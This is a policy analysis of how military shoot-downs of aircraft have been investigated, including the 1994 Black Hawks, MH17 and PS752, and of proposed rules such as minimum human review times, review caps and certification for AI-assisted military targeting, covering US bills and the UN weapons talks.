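On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish civilians. The Air Force accident board that investigated had access to the wreckage, the radio recordings and the people involved, and it published thousands of pages of evidence.

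About eight minutes passed between the lead F-15 pilot's first report of a radar contact and the missile launches. He flew past the helicopters at high speed and identified them as Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. His wingman replied that he saw two helicopters but did not confirm the type, and the lead pilot took this as agreement. They fired about two minutes later. The F-15s were several times faster than the helicopters and could have made another pass.

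The crew of the American radar plane controlling the area had spoken to the Black Hawks that morning but did not warn the fighters. The helicopters were also transmitting the wrong identification code for the zone, because the Army crews did not know the Air Force expected them to change codes at the border.

Scott Snook, an Army officer who had been wounded by friendly fire, used this evidence in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). He argued that the helicopter crews, the fighter pilots and the radar crew had each slowly adapted their written procedures to suit their daily work, which he called *practical drift*. Their habits worked well until the day the groups depended on one another. Nancy Leveson later mapped the same operation as a control system, concentrating on what each person believed and on the missing feedback that would have corrected mistaken beliefs. For example, nobody regularly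 told the Army crews that their code was wrong.

Snook's account explains how the gap between rules and practice grew, while Leveson's is more helpful for deciding what to change. Snook and Leveson both had the benefit of hindsight, which makes it easier to tell a fatal habit from the many harmless ones. But neither could have learned much from a two-page summary like the one the Pentagon released on Baghuz.

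No one was convicted. The Air Force charged the wingman with negligent homicide and then dropped the case. The lead pilot testified under immunity. A court-martial acquitted an officer from the radar plane, the only person to stand trial. In 1995 the Air Force's chief of staff, dissatisfied with the earlier discipline, barred several of those involved from flying duties for at least three years.

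### Malaysia Airlines Flight 17

A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people, most of them Dutch. Ukraine had the right to lead the accident investigation but delegated it to the Dutch Safety Board, which was hard to accuse of protecting the Ukrainian military. Russian-backed separatists controlled the crash site. They handed over the flight recorders after a few days, but the board's investigators did not reach the wreckage until November.

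The board reported in October 2015 that a warhead from a Buk, a Russian-made air defence missile, had exploded beside the cockpit. It traced the launch to an area of about 320 square kilometres. It also found that Ukraine had enough reason to close the airspace, and that 160 airliners had flown over the area that day before controllers closed it. It did not try to establish who fired or why, because it regarded those as questions for a criminal investigation.

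A joint team of police and prosecutors from five countries conducted the criminal investigation into the downing of Flight MH17. It identified the launch site and traced the missile system to a Russian brigade. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men who had helped deploy the missile, but investigators have never publicly identified the crew that fired it. We therefore don't know how long the crew looked at the aircraft, what their radar showed them, or who gave the order. The team suspended its work in February 2023 after exhausting its leads. Neither its investigation nor the Dutch Safety Board's separate inquiry has produced even a rough estimate of how long the crew had to review the target.

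In May 2025 the ICAO Council found that Russia had broken Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which forbids the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight, in the downing of MH17. Two months later the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible. Eurojust, the EU's judicial agency, has published a report for prosecutors on that judgment, including the court's findings on the MH17 investigation.

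Russia has gone to the ICJ to have the ICAO Council's decision overturned, according to RuNews24.ru's *Россия дала бой Совету ИКАО* (2026). In November 2026 it said it would use the case to expose bias among the investigators and courts that had blamed it, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). EJIL: Talk!'s *Opening the Door to Collective Enforcement* (2026) describes proposals that the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly adopted in September to secure payment of the European Court of Human Rights' awards against Russia.

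### Ukraine International Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that US forces used, then put its air defences on high alert. About four hours later, a unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 a few minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the plane.

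Under Annex 13, Iran led the investigation of its own missile unit. Its accident board belonged to the civil aviation authority, which reported to a government minister. *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021) reports that Iran let two investigators from Canada's Transportation Safety Board spend six days in Tehran, which was more than the rules required. But Iran never gave Canada the status that would have let its investigators listen to the cockpit recording. By the time foreign investigators could examine the site, bulldozers had been over it and workers had removed most of the wreckage.

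Iran's final report, in March 2021, said the launcher's crew had misaligned it by 105 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport to the south-east seemed to be approaching from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. It said the operator could not reach his superiors and fired without permission. Fox and Van Themsche considered this explanation plausible but unsupported by evidence. According to DW, Iran's aviation authority accepted that the operator could have recognised an airliner despite the misalignment.

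The Iranian board treated the military's conduct as outside its remit. It did not explain why the launcher was misaligned, how well the operator was trained or why communications failed. Its recommendations did not address the missile launch, which it had named as the cause of the crash.

A general of the Guard Corps said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had "10 seconds to decide". The general commanded the force that fired and spoke three days after the crash, so the figure deserves some caution. Even if it is right, it covers only the last decision before the first missile. The operator fired a second missile about 30 seconds later. By Iran's own account, the unit moved to its final position at 04:54, 78 minutes before the airliner took off.

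Canada set up a separate forensic team of officials, who used public videos, technical data on the launcher and classified intelligence. The team found no evidence of a planned attack and agreed that the operator had probably misidentified the aircraft. But it thought his commanders had missed many chances to notice the fault. Four other airliners had left the airport between the move and the shoot-down, and each should have appeared on the radar in the wrong direction. If the operator had asked his commanders about those flights, as Iran said its procedures required, the error should have been discovered.

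Iran had already responded to part of this argument, saying that the unit had been on standby until five minutes before take-off. The Canadians thought that unlikely on a night of high alert. Their reasoning is sensible, but they had no logs from this unit, so they relied on how such units normally work. Canada was also seeking reparations from Iran, and readers cannot check the classified material.

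An Iranian military court convicted ten people in 2023 and gave the unit's commander the longest sentence. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have brought two international cases against Iran. One, at the ICJ, relies on a 1971 treaty against attacks on civil aviation. The other went to the ICAO Council in January 2024 under Article 3 bis.

The council rejected Iran's objections in March 2025 by 21 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions. In its appeal to the ICJ, *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2025), Iran argues that the four states never negotiated in good faith because they wanted it to admit liability first. Brazil's representative on the council had some sympathy with this argument. Interfax-Ukraine (2026) reported that the four states filed their reply on 27 March 2026. The council's case is on hold until the court rules, according to PS752 Justice's *The Case Timeline*, kept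 by the victims' families. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

Iran also tells the court in its appeal that its accident board "independently confirmed" the military's account. It is using the board's report, which was supposed to assign no blame, as evidence in its defence. The report attributes the error to one operator who broke the rules. That may not help Iran much in law, since a state is responsible for what its soldiers do even when they exceed their orders.

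The latest case has no final report yet to test in the same way. An Azerbaijan Airlines jet crashed in Kazakhstan in December 2024, killing 38 people, and President Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that Russian air defence missiles had exploded near it. *Россия и Азербайджан договорились о компенсациях за крушение самолета AZAL* (Петрова, 2026) reports that the two countries announced a settlement with compensation in April 2026. Kazakhstan, which leads the investigation, is setting up a new accident investigation body (*Расследовать авиакатастрофы в Казахстане будет новая организация*, Forbes.kz, 2026). Now that Russia and Azerbaijan have settled, they have less reason to press for a full explanation.

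### Independence without access

The four completed inquiries differed most in whether the investigators were independent and whether they could question the people who fired.

| | Iran Air 655 | Black Hawks | Flight 17 | Flight 752 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead investigator | ICAO | US Air Force | Dutch Safety Board | Iran's accident board |
| Independent of the force that fired? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
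| Access to the site | Recorders lost at sea | Good | Delayed by more than three months | Site bulldozed before foreign investigators could examine it |
| Evidence from the people who fired | Mostly through the US Navy | Direct | None | An outline of the military's account |
| Explanation of the decision to fire | Mostly the Navy's | Detailed | None | Brief, with little evidence |

None of these inquiries had both independence and direct access to the people who fired. Civil investigators normally get both because an airline that refuses to cooperate can lose its licence and its customers, while an air force faces neither threat. Iran's board chose not to examine the military, even though both belonged to the same state.

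A military's investigation of itself can also be much weaker than the Air Force's investigation of the 1994 Black Hawk shoot-down. Hathaway and Khan point out that after the 2019 strike at Baghuz in Syria, the unit that had ordered the strike also assessed the civilian casualties. The Air Force board had reasons to be more thorough, because the dead included American soldiers and allied officers whose families and governments could demand answers.

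In 2022, dozens of states backed Canada's paper *ICAO Efforts to Enhance the Credibility and Transparency of Annex 13*, which argued that a state involved in a shoot-down has a conflict of interest even if it follows every existing rule. Many states do not follow all of the rules. In ICAO's audits, states had effectively implemented an average of only 57% of the accident investigation items checked, the lowest score of any area.

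ICAO adopted an amendment on 27 March 2026, after years of campaigning by families of the Flight 752 victims. From November 2028, a state with a conflict of interest will have guidance on handing the investigation to another state or a regional body, or inviting outsiders to observe. The amendment also requires that investigators have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay.

The amendment would probably have changed little about Iran's investigation. Delegation and observers are optional, and Iran, which bulldozed the crash site, would have been unlikely to invite observers. The access rule is stronger, but Iran could still have argued that its military files were outside the investigation. States can also opt out of parts of the rules. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) explains that the amendment is binding, but that a state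 can notify ICAO that its own practice differs if it finds a standard impracticable.

An inquiry into a strike on a building probably needs a source of independence other than the choice of lead country. A military could let an outside investigator with a security clearance question its staff and read the decision record. The military would give up less control than in an Annex 13 inquiry led by the country that was hit, and the investigator would get the evidence that the Dutch board lacked.

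### Evidence at the site and evidence at headquarters

Wreckage, missile fragments and videos can establish which weapon hit an aircraft, but they cannot show what the operator saw on his screen or whether his radio was working. In the Flight 752 case, this evidence identified the weapon quickly, even though the crash site was bulldozed, because residents had photographed the fragments and filmed the missiles.

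If a strike hits a clinic that the target file lists as a warehouse, investigators at the site can count the dead, identify the missile and show that the building had beds in it. But the old label, the hidden warning and the order to review 60 files an hour are on the attacker's computers. To investigate review time, they therefore need access to headquarters more than access to the site.

An enemy that controls the crash site can still seriously hamper an inquiry. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, killing 269 people, Soviet divers recovered the flight recorders and the government hid them, so ICAO's first inquiry had to work without them. Russia handed over the tapes and recordings of Soviet air defence commanders about ten years later, only after the Soviet state and most of its reasons for secrecy had gone. ICAO then reopened the case and concluded that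 the commanders had assumed the airliner was an American spy plane and had not made every effort to identify it.

After a strike like the one on Minab, Iran has the ruins and the remains, and the United States has the target file. Because the two countries are enemies, each can reasonably suspect the other of selecting what it shares. A neutral body could accept evidence from both and say which parts it had verified, but it would need the attacker's consent to see the target file, which is the more important evidence.

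### Secrecy and disclosure

Crashes in conflict zones make up a disproportionate share of the investigations that never produce a full public report, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because publishing exactly how radar crews tell airliners from bombers could help bomber crews pose as civilian flights.

Dutch prosecutors partly got around the problem of secret evidence in the Flight 17 case. The United States had intelligence on the missile launch but would not release the satellite images behind it. Instead, it gave the prosecutors a written summary they could use, and a Dutch prosecutor with the right clearance examined some of the underlying material. The public still had to trust that prosecutor, but that is easier than trusting the government that collected the images.

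A similar arrangement could work for a strike on a listed building. An outsider with a security clearance could confirm that the picture in the file was two years old and that a warning had been available, without revealing which satellite took it. The arrangement would work less well if the error came from a human informant, since even a short summary might identify him.

Secrecy rules can also obstruct other inquiries. Canada's Transportation Safety Board took part in the Iranian investigation, so Annex 13 barred it from sharing what it had learned with Canada's forensic team, which had to reconstruct events without that information. The rule protects witnesses and keeps states willing to share evidence, but here it also shielded Iran, which was investigating itself, from scrutiny by one of the few bodies able to check its work.

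### Can investigators promise witnesses protection?

Promising confidentiality is harder after a strike than after an ordinary crash because some strikes are war crimes. The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, the most serious violations, and to try them or hand them over to another state that will.

Suppose the reviewer who approved the strike on the clinic tells a safety investigator in confidence that she had noticed the ambulances before she approved it. If the investigator keeps her statement confidential, the state is concealing evidence of a possible war crime. If he gives it to a prosecutor, the next reviewer will keep quiet, and the military may never learn why its reviewers ignore ambulances.

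When safety investigators promise witnesses that their statements won't be used against them, the usual way to keep prosecution possible is to run a second inquiry alongside the first, as the Air Force does after its own crashes, and leave the prosecutor to prove the facts from other evidence. This worked for physical evidence in the MH17 inquiries, where the Dutch Safety Board and the criminal investigators both used the recovered wreckage and each kept to its own questions. No member of the missile crew spoke to either inquiry, so the case did not test the promise to witnesses.

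The reply is less convincing when the case depends on what someone was thinking. Flight data can often prove a pilot's error without his confession. A decision record could show that the ambulances were on the reviewer's screen, but a war crimes charge depends on whether she noticed them, and her confidential statement may be the only direct evidence of that.

Without the promise, a reviewer with a good lawyer would probably have said nothing. The promise can therefore prevent a conviction only if the reviewer would have talked anyway, which does happen, particularly in the first hours after a strike.

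Keeping the inquiries apart is also difficult. In 1990 a US appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, because his televised testimony to Congress under immunity might have influenced witnesses at his trial. A confidential interview is easier to keep secret, but if a prosecutor learns of the reviewer's statement, even through gossip, the defense could argue that it influenced the case.

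One possible compromise is to protect careless mistakes but not deliberate or reckless ones. Carelessness alone is not a war crime under the main treaties, so the state would not lose a war crimes case by promising confidentiality to a reviewer who carelessly missed an old date. But the investigator learns which kind of mistake it was only by hearing the reviewer's answer. The Air Force's rule that safety investigators must stop when they find evidence of a crime has the same weakness. A witness who knows the rule and did something reckless has good reason to lie.

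Militaries can reduce the conflict by relying less on confessions. They could immediately copy the decision record and give it to both inquiries, so that neither needs the other's interviews to establish the basic facts. Safety investigators could then use their confidential interviews to ask why reviewers skip checks, which matters for prevention even if no one admits to skipping a particular one.

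### Who has to act on the recommendations?

After Flight 17, the Dutch Safety Board recommended that states at war close their airspace and warn airlines sooner. In a follow-up report, which Fox and Van Themsche quote, the board concluded that such states would not restrict their airspace voluntarily. Iran's conduct before Flight 752 was shot down was consistent with this conclusion. Iran kept most of its airspace open during the alert and did not warn airlines until after the crash. Eight other aircraft had already left Tehran since the missile attack on Iraq.

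Iran's reasons for this are unclear, but a state that closes its airspace loses money and may reveal that it expects an attack. A foreign safety board's recommendation does little to outweigh those concerns. The NTSB's system of public replies works better because American agencies have to explain a refusal to Congress and the press. A legislature could impose the same duty on its own military, but a foreign investigator could not.

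Civil aviation also depends on a shared interest in safety. Airlines, manufacturers and governments all lose when an aircraft crashes, even a competitor's, so a lesson from one country is useful everywhere. Some of that shared interest remained after airliners were shot down, because almost every state has citizens who fly. It was strongest after the Black Hawk shoot-down, because the people who fired and most of those who died were on the same side.

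The incentive to share information is weakest when a strike kills an enemy's civilians. The attacker may want to avoid such mistakes, which waste weapons and turn allies against the war. But it has little reason to reveal weaknesses that the enemy could exploit, for instance by hiding missiles in the kind of building the attacker's software tends to misread. The country that was hit may not want to help the attacker aim better either. If Iran showed US investigators exactly how their map of Minab was out of date, it would help them find the naval unit's new location.

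## Would a minimum review time make responsibility clearer?

A legal minimum of a few seconds would help most with weapons that can fire almost as soon as they find a target. To let one fire sooner, someone would have to break a measurable rule or sign an exception to it. The minimum would change little for strikes on buildings already on a target list. The 20-second checks in Gaza were four times as long as the most specific proposed minimum, and the US military had years to check the school in Minab. Other reforms would put more pressure on the people who set the pace of reviews or buy the software, though several of these reforms are better suited to strikes on buildings than to defense against incoming missiles.

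### The case for five seconds

ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* argues that at least five seconds should pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. In its longer paper from April 2026, ARI asks Congress to write this into law. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. The law would also exclude systems that have to react faster than a person can, such as Trophy, which protects vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds.

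ARI illustrates the problem with an imaginary officer on a destroyer. Her screen shows, with 94% confidence, a fast attack boat closing on her ships. She has time to read the number and approve the strike, but not to ask whether the radio signal the software picked up came from the boat in the picture. At 40 knots the boat would cover about 100 metres in five seconds, so a short wait would usually do little harm. It might let her notice that the picture shows a fishing boat, but it probably wouldn't let her trace the signal.

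ARI bases its choice of five seconds on three other figures. It cites research on drivers taking back control from automated cars, and writes that people need at least three seconds to build even minimal awareness and that extra time brings diminishing returns after about seven. It also cites military research in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made it harder to tell friends from enemies, and treats ten seconds as the point where waiting causes real problems. Five seconds is above the first figure and below the other two. ARI presents it as a minimum, and expects forces to allow longer where many civilians are nearby or the target is ambiguous.

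ARI's best argument is that a legal minimum, whatever its length, makes a person's approval the default, so an officer who wants a weapon to fire without it has to justify the exception. At present, the officer who wants to keep a person involved may have to justify the delay.

### How good is the evidence?

The driving studies suggest that someone can't make sense of a moving scene in only a second or two, but they don't identify a particular cut-off, because awareness improved gradually with more time. UN rules normally give the driver of an automated car ten seconds before it starts to stop, twice the five seconds ARI would give someone to decide whether to kill.

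Five seconds is even less useful for a target file, since a person can read only about 20 words in that time.

The case for the ten-second limit is even weaker, because the research behind it was about outdated data. A friendly truck travelling at 50 km/h moves about 140 metres in ten seconds, so if the map is ten seconds old, an officer could easily mistake the truck for something else. An officer who watches a live picture for ten seconds doesn't have this problem, so the research doesn't show that ten seconds of thinking does any harm.

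ARI also relies on the Tornado shootdown. It says the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry put the time at one minute. Even if ARI were right, the example would count against its five-second minimum, because ARI argues that ten seconds was too short for a trained operator to override the system. ARI concedes that five seconds might not have prevented the accident and says only that a minimum can "make a fix possible".

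The planned exclusion for intercepting incoming munitions would probably have exempted both the Tornado and F-18 shootdowns, because in each case the Patriot system had wrongly reported an incoming missile. Congress could avoid this by naming the exempt systems, such as Trophy, rather than exempting anything that a computer labels as a missile.

The proposal also measures elapsed time, which may be much longer than the time a person spends on each target. If software recommends fifty targets at once and the operator approves them all after five seconds, she has had an average of a tenth of a second for each. To prevent this, a rule would have to require five seconds per target for each reviewer.

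### Objections and replies

ARI accepts that a delay could give an advantage to an enemy whose weapons engage at machine speed. It answers that commanders could waive the rule, and that a person can often approve a target quickly. It quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wrote that militaries could often keep a person in the loop "without sacrificing much in the way of a time delay".

That answer works less well for a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed. Nobody can see its recommendation, so a five-second minimum would in effect forbid it to fire. ARI calls lost communications the strongest case for autonomy, but also the situation where errors are most dangerous, because no one can stop them. For such drones, the rule for granting waivers would matter more than the number of seconds.

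Waivers could become routine. On the first day of a large war, a commander might waive the minimum for a whole region, and a classified notice to Congress weeks later would not restrain him much. Congress could make each waiver expire after a few days, limit it to one type of target, and require the Pentagon to publish the number granted. A signed waiver would at least show investigators who waived the minimum and why.

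A reviewer also can't spot a bad database entry in five seconds. ARI replies that services can set longer minimums. But its proposal wouldn't require them to, and a commander with a deadline has a reason to stop at the legal minimum.

The most serious objection is that the rule could shift blame to the reviewer. After a mistaken strike, the military could say she had all the time the law required. Small Wars Journal calls this kind of burden on the final operator "accountability by default". ARI agrees that time is not enough without training, a good interface and a command culture in which people are expected to question the software. The rule protects the reviewer only if investigators examine those conditions too.

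Congress could deal with much of this by stating that meeting the minimum doesn't prove a review was adequate. US negligence law generally treats safety regulations this way, so a company that complies with one may still have been negligent. The law could also protect reviewers, as Britain plans to protect drivers, by not holding them responsible for errors they couldn't have found with the file and time they had.

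An article in Small Wars Journal proposes a "time test", in which legal reviews would set realistic time standards for the judgment a person has to make. This is more sensible than setting the same minimum time for every target, but someone would have to measure how many known errors reviewers catch in one, five and ten minutes.

### Who would answer under other designs?

Two cases show how the alternatives differ. In the first, a reviewer whose operations chief has ordered 60 reviews an hour approves a strike on a clinic that an old file lists as a warehouse. In the second, an air defence crew has 200 seconds before a suspected missile lands, but the radar contact may be an airliner.

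| Design | Who would mainly answer | The clinic | The suspected missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-second minimum | Whoever set the weapon to fire sooner or signed the waiver | Almost no effect | Probably exempt |
| Longer minimum for planned targets | Planners and the commander who set the schedule | Helps if reviewers also get new information | Does not apply |
| Cap on targets per reviewer | The commander who assigns staff | More time with the same old file | May mean more operators on duty |
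| Named officer for pace | That officer | The operations chief has to defend 60 files an hour | Covers staffing and settings chosen beforehand |
| Certification before purchase | The supplier and the officials who accepted the system | Could keep the "last checked" date on the screen | Could reveal false alarms before deployment |
| Pause and outside audit after grave harm | Military leaders, and others whom the audit identifies | Too late for the clinic, but may prevent the next error | Dangerous without a fallback |

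A longer minimum for planned targets would suit the clinic case better than five seconds does. But the law should also require a recent image or another independent source, because extra time with the same old picture would add little. It would need a firm definition of "planned", or a commander could relabel a building as a short-notice target to avoid the longer review. The law could, for example, count as planned any building that has been in the database for more than a week.

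A cap on the number of targets each person reviews would make the commander choose between more staff and fewer strikes. Suppose no one may review more than 60 targets in a twelve-hour shift, which allows an average of 12 minutes for each. If every target needs two sign-offs, twenty reviewers can handle 600. A commander who wants to hit a thousand in a day would have to find 14 more reviewers or leave 400 for later. A cap also lets reviewers spend longer on doubtful files, which a fixed time per target doesn't encourage. In missile defence, the enemy decides how many missiles arrive, so a strict cap could leave no one to approve intercepting some of them.

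Naming an officer responsible for the pace of reviews would help when several people each make a small change and nobody notices that reviews have shrunk to a minute. The officer would need figures on how long reviews take and how many errors they miss, and the power to slow the work down. Without that power, the officer would be a scapegoat. If a president or a senior commander imposed a deadline over the officer's objection, a written order would show who had set the pace. In the missile crew's case, the officer could answer only for earlier decisions, such as leaving a battery in automatic mode or without air traffic data.

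Certification would reach the people who build and buy the software. ARI wants suppliers to show that a system is reliable before they win a contract, and to deliver a model card listing its training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. ARI cites the example of Maven's image recognition, which developers had trained on imagery from the Middle East and Afghanistan. It was of little use in Ukraine in 2022 until they added local images.

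The Pentagon would have to build much of this process. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an imaginary AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the planning steps of the department's main route for buying software. They found weak or missing instructions on managing training data, tracing models, deciding when to retrain them and noticing when their performance declines. They studied documents, so some programme offices may do better in practice than the rules require.

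Certification might also protect the supplier, because a model card that lists a failure is good evidence that the supplier gave the government the warning that the *Boyle* defence requires. More of the responsibility would then fall on the officials who bought the system anyway. That seems fair if they understood the card, but victims would still find it hard to sue them.

A mandatory pause has the advantage that no one has to guess how much review time is enough. Foreign Policy In Focus proposes a "civilian stop rule", under which credible evidence of grave harm would suspend the system's use in comparable missions, start an independent review of the data and approvals, and require the military to explain the system's role publicly. The idea comes from software companies that stop releasing new features when a service fails too often.

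A pause after Minab could have mattered a great deal. The initial inquiry pointed to US forces within a week, and those forces struck roughly 7,500 of the campaign's 13,000 targets after 11 March. Suspending Maven altogether would have been a major loss in the middle of a war, and the problem may have been the database rather than the software. A narrower pause on strikes against buildings with old records would have addressed the known error with much less disruption.

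The rule would also need someone other than the attacker to decide when evidence is credible, since President Trump initially blamed Iran for the strike. An enemy might invent deaths to trigger a pause. A pause in missile defence could also get people killed, so crews would need another way to operate during the audit.

### What Congress is considering

None of the main bills appears to set a minimum review time in seconds. Senator Gillibrand's comes closest in substance. According to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026), it would require designated decision-makers with documented authority and the practical ability to override or shut down a system, and it covers support for lethal targeting. A person with one second to react arguably has no practical ability to override anything, but a court or an inspector general would still have to decide how many seconds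 are enough.

Under Senator Schiff's bill, a designated commander would keep ultimate authority over any use of force involving an AI-enabled autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, MeriTalk reports. This would make clear who is in charge of the strike, but that commander may not be the person who set the pace of the reviews. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, from March, would bar autonomous weapons from killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment", as Responsible Statecraft quotes it. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* adds that it would also bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or spy on Americans.

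The annual defence authorisation act is the most likely way for any of this to become law. Senator Kelly added a provision to the Senate version that would turn Directive 3000.09 into a statute, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The Pentagon could then not weaken the rule on its own, which matters because the White House has ordered it to rewrite the directive. But the statute would keep the directive's standard, which treats a shortage of time as a reason to accept less human judgment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate committee left out Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons.

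The House committee's version is more relevant to target lists because it would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that supports or materially influences target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to engage. Foreign Policy In Focus calls this a start, but points out that it would not automatically pause a system after a disaster.

A House text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is dated 8 December. Its AI provisions will bind the Pentagon only if they become law.

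Senators also wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth on 11 March with questions about the school and other civilian casualties in Iran. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) suggests what members should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. A congressional committee could request review times in a classified session if publishing them would help an enemy.

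### The UN talks

International rules are further away. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Before its review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft agreement in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 2028 instead.

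The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 in the morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the other phrase was gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other reports agree on the result.

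A group of government experts now has until 2028 to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, and states will then decide whether it is binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. Switzerland, which presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was also positive but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty.

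The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Such rules could include a minimum time for a person to intervene. But the treaty talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without a person, so even a strong treaty might not cover a reviewer who approves a list of buildings ranked by software, however little time she has for each.
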